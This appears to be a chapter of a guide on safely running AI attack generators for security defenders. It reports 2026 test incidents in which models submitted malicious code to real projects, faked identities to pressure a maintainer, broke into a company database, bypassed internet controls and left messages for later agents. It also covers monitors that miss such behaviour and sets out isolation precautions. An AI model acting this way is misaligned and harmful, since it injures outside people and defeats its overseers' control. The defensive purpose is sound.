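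In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The unsanctioned activity started on July 25, but staff discovered it only on July 28, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

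No model broke out of its sandbox. AISI had opened the connection for downloads, and the models found other uses for it.

Writing training data is a milder task than breaking into a network, so such behaviour would probably be much rarer than nine runs in 43. But a generator may run thousands of times. If one run in 10,000 went wrong, the chance of at least one bad run in 20,000 would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%.

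Telling the model that its target is real may not stop it from attacking. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI replayed the case with a clear statement that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model agreed, when asked, that attacking would be harmful. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that Anthropic also replayed the case from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

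AISI had not originally told the models to avoid using the internet in this way, and the replays began partway through the task, so the results don't show that a direct prohibition would fail. But different models behaved very differently in the same situation, which makes a prompt a poor substitute for a blocked connection. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and the same standard makes sense for a setup that generates attacks.

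### When "offline" is a mistake

Operators can also be wrong about whether a model is offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had given it access.

In one of these cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Security scanners installed the package, and the model used credentials the scanners exposed to enter a real security company's database. Kumari reports that the model kept treating its surroundings as simulated despite evidence that they were real. Wrongly telling a model that it is offline may be worse than saying nothing, because it gives the model a reason to dismiss such evidence.

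Anthropic's first search for these cases covered about 141,000 test records but missed a group of tests that also had internet access, including the one that led to the fourth incident. A later search covered 481 million records and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but found nothing else as serious. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before each test would have taken far less work.

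The block also has to hold if the model tries to bypass it. OpenAI said that during internal testing its models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that an autonomous agent had reached some of its internal datasets and service credentials.

Anthropic and AISI have since tightened their controls. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and requires outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed its test design.

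Anthropic also built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a useful second barrier, but Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. Blocking the connection avoids this problem because it works regardless of the model's reasoning.

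### Which connections a generator needs

Many generators need no internet access. Google's Simula prompts a model and saves the text it returns, so the model can act only if other software runs what it wrote. The risk is greater when a team lets the model run code, for instance to check that a generated attack works. That code should run on an isolated machine.

Most frontier models run on their developers' computers, so a team that uses one can't cut every network connection. The team can use a small program to forward prompts and return text, and block all other outbound connections from the machine that runs the code. But the model's developer still receives the prompts and the attacks.

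A team that can't accept this can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own isolated machines. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap matters little for many defenders, since even Google's reverse-shell classifier learned from a model now far behind the best.

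### Protecting the attack collection

The danger of an attack collection depends on what it adds to public knowledge. Google's synthetic reverse shells are quick to generate and mostly vary known methods, so stealing them would save an attacker little effort. A list of attacks that a deployed defender misses is much more useful to an attacker, because each one works until the defender's next update.

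An attacker who steals the training data can also train a copy of the classifier and practise attacks on it without sending the real classifier any suspicious inputs.

The Paraphrase Project's variants of toxins and other harmful proteins needed stricter protection because they might help someone get a dangerous order past DNA screening. The researchers made the sensitive data and methods available only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose. Biosecurity experts review each request, and approved users sign an agreement. The researchers used open-source design software, so a skilled person could still make similar variants. The restrictions mainly stop less skilled people from getting a ready-made collection.

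Anthropic built its nuclear classifier without receiving the most sensitive material. Staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. According to Anthropic, they then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could read. The agency also supplied example prompts for the synthetic test and checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

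This arrangement may have left gaps that Anthropic could not know about, because the list would have had to omit any warning sign that was itself too secret to share.

### The cost to outside checking

Restricting access to attack data makes a defender harder to verify. An outsider needs the protein variants to confirm a DNA-screening tool's detection rate, and needs to read the examples to check for wrong labels. Without this data, a customer has to rely on the maker's word or run a weaker test.

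As a compromise, a trusted organisation could hold the attacks, run other people's defenders on them and publish only the results for each technique. Outsiders could then see if a defender had low recall on the attacks in the collection, but not which attacks the collection was missing.

There is also little agreement on how to give outsiders access safely. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, published by Compare the Cloud, describes a study by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The study found that outside evaluators' access to frontier models varies widely between companies and countries, with no common framework. It looked at tests of the models themselves, but people checking a defender's attack data would probably face similar problems.

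### Who gets a model without the usual filters

Some defenders have trouble getting a generator to write attacks at all. A request for attack examples can look the same whether it comes from a detector's designer or a criminal, so a filter that blocks the criminal will often block the designer too.

Anthropic offers one of its models in two forms. According to the models' system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that access to Mythos 5 is by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

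Vetting the user doesn't make the model safer to run. Glasswing's partners receive the same model that acted against real targets in AISI's test and, as in the test, it runs without Fable 5's filters. AISI says its test conditions did not reflect commercial use, but a partner that gave the model a hard task, tools and an open internet connection would recreate several of them.

The main argument for limiting such models to a few holders is the damage that models as capable as those in the Zero Energy test could do. A small group of users is also easier to vet and monitor, and the developer can withdraw access from anyone who misuses it.

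Defenders can lose access too. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, and access later returned for a limited group of approved US organisations. AISI said in September that no organisation outside the US had access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent. If access were interrupted, a frozen defender would keep running but would get no updates from the generating model.

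Restricting access also delays attackers only for a limited time. If open models remain four to seven months behind frontier models, attackers will soon have similar abilities without applying for access, while defenders who follow the rules may still be waiting for approval.

Narrow defenders partly resolve this conflict, because the few who hold the generator can share the defenders built with it and keep the generator itself restricted. The Paraphrase Project shared its patches widely while restricting the protein data. Recipients have to trust a defender they can't fully check, and any gap or backdoor in it would reach all of them. That risk seems acceptable for dangerous biology, where the attack material could do great harm. Reverse shells are already well known, so there is much less reason to restrict generators for them.

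### Running the workshop

*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, covers tests in which AI agents can run code or use credentials and networks. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its advice applies equally well to generating attacks, and together with the incidents of 2026 it supports the following precautions:

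1. **Isolate the network.** Block all outbound traffic from machines that run the generator's code, except any necessary link to a hosted model. Download tools in advance so that nobody needs to open a connection later. Someone who did not build the environment should try to reach the internet from inside it before each run. Meta now requires independent checks of isolation, after a contractor's error gave its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and the model altered a real website's database.

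2. **Limit what the generator can use and learn.** Give it only the permissions it needs, with credentials that expire quickly. Remove names and internal documents that have nothing to do with the job. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

3. **Send artifacts out by a one-way path.** A separate program should collect the finished rule, classifier or code, reject anything with an unexpected format or size, and hold it for a person's approval. Training a classifier inside the workshop means that the attack examples never have to leave. New attacks from live service should come in separately, between runs, because they may contain instructions aimed at the generator.

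4. **Log everything and watch it live.** Record prompts, actions and attempted connections on a machine the generator can't alter. Operators should be able to stop a run immediately and should practise doing so. The logs will contain attacks, so they need the same protection as the collection.

5. **Keep only what the team will use again.** That usually means the examples needed for retraining and for repeating old tests, with access limited to named people. For the rest, a record of the prompts, results and a digital fingerprint of the data may be enough. If even the prompts are hazardous, keep only the results and the fingerprint.

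6. **Delete the rest on a fixed date.** Wipe working machines after each run, and find out how long the developer of a hosted model keeps prompts and answers. Deletion can't remove material that has already left the workshop. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.
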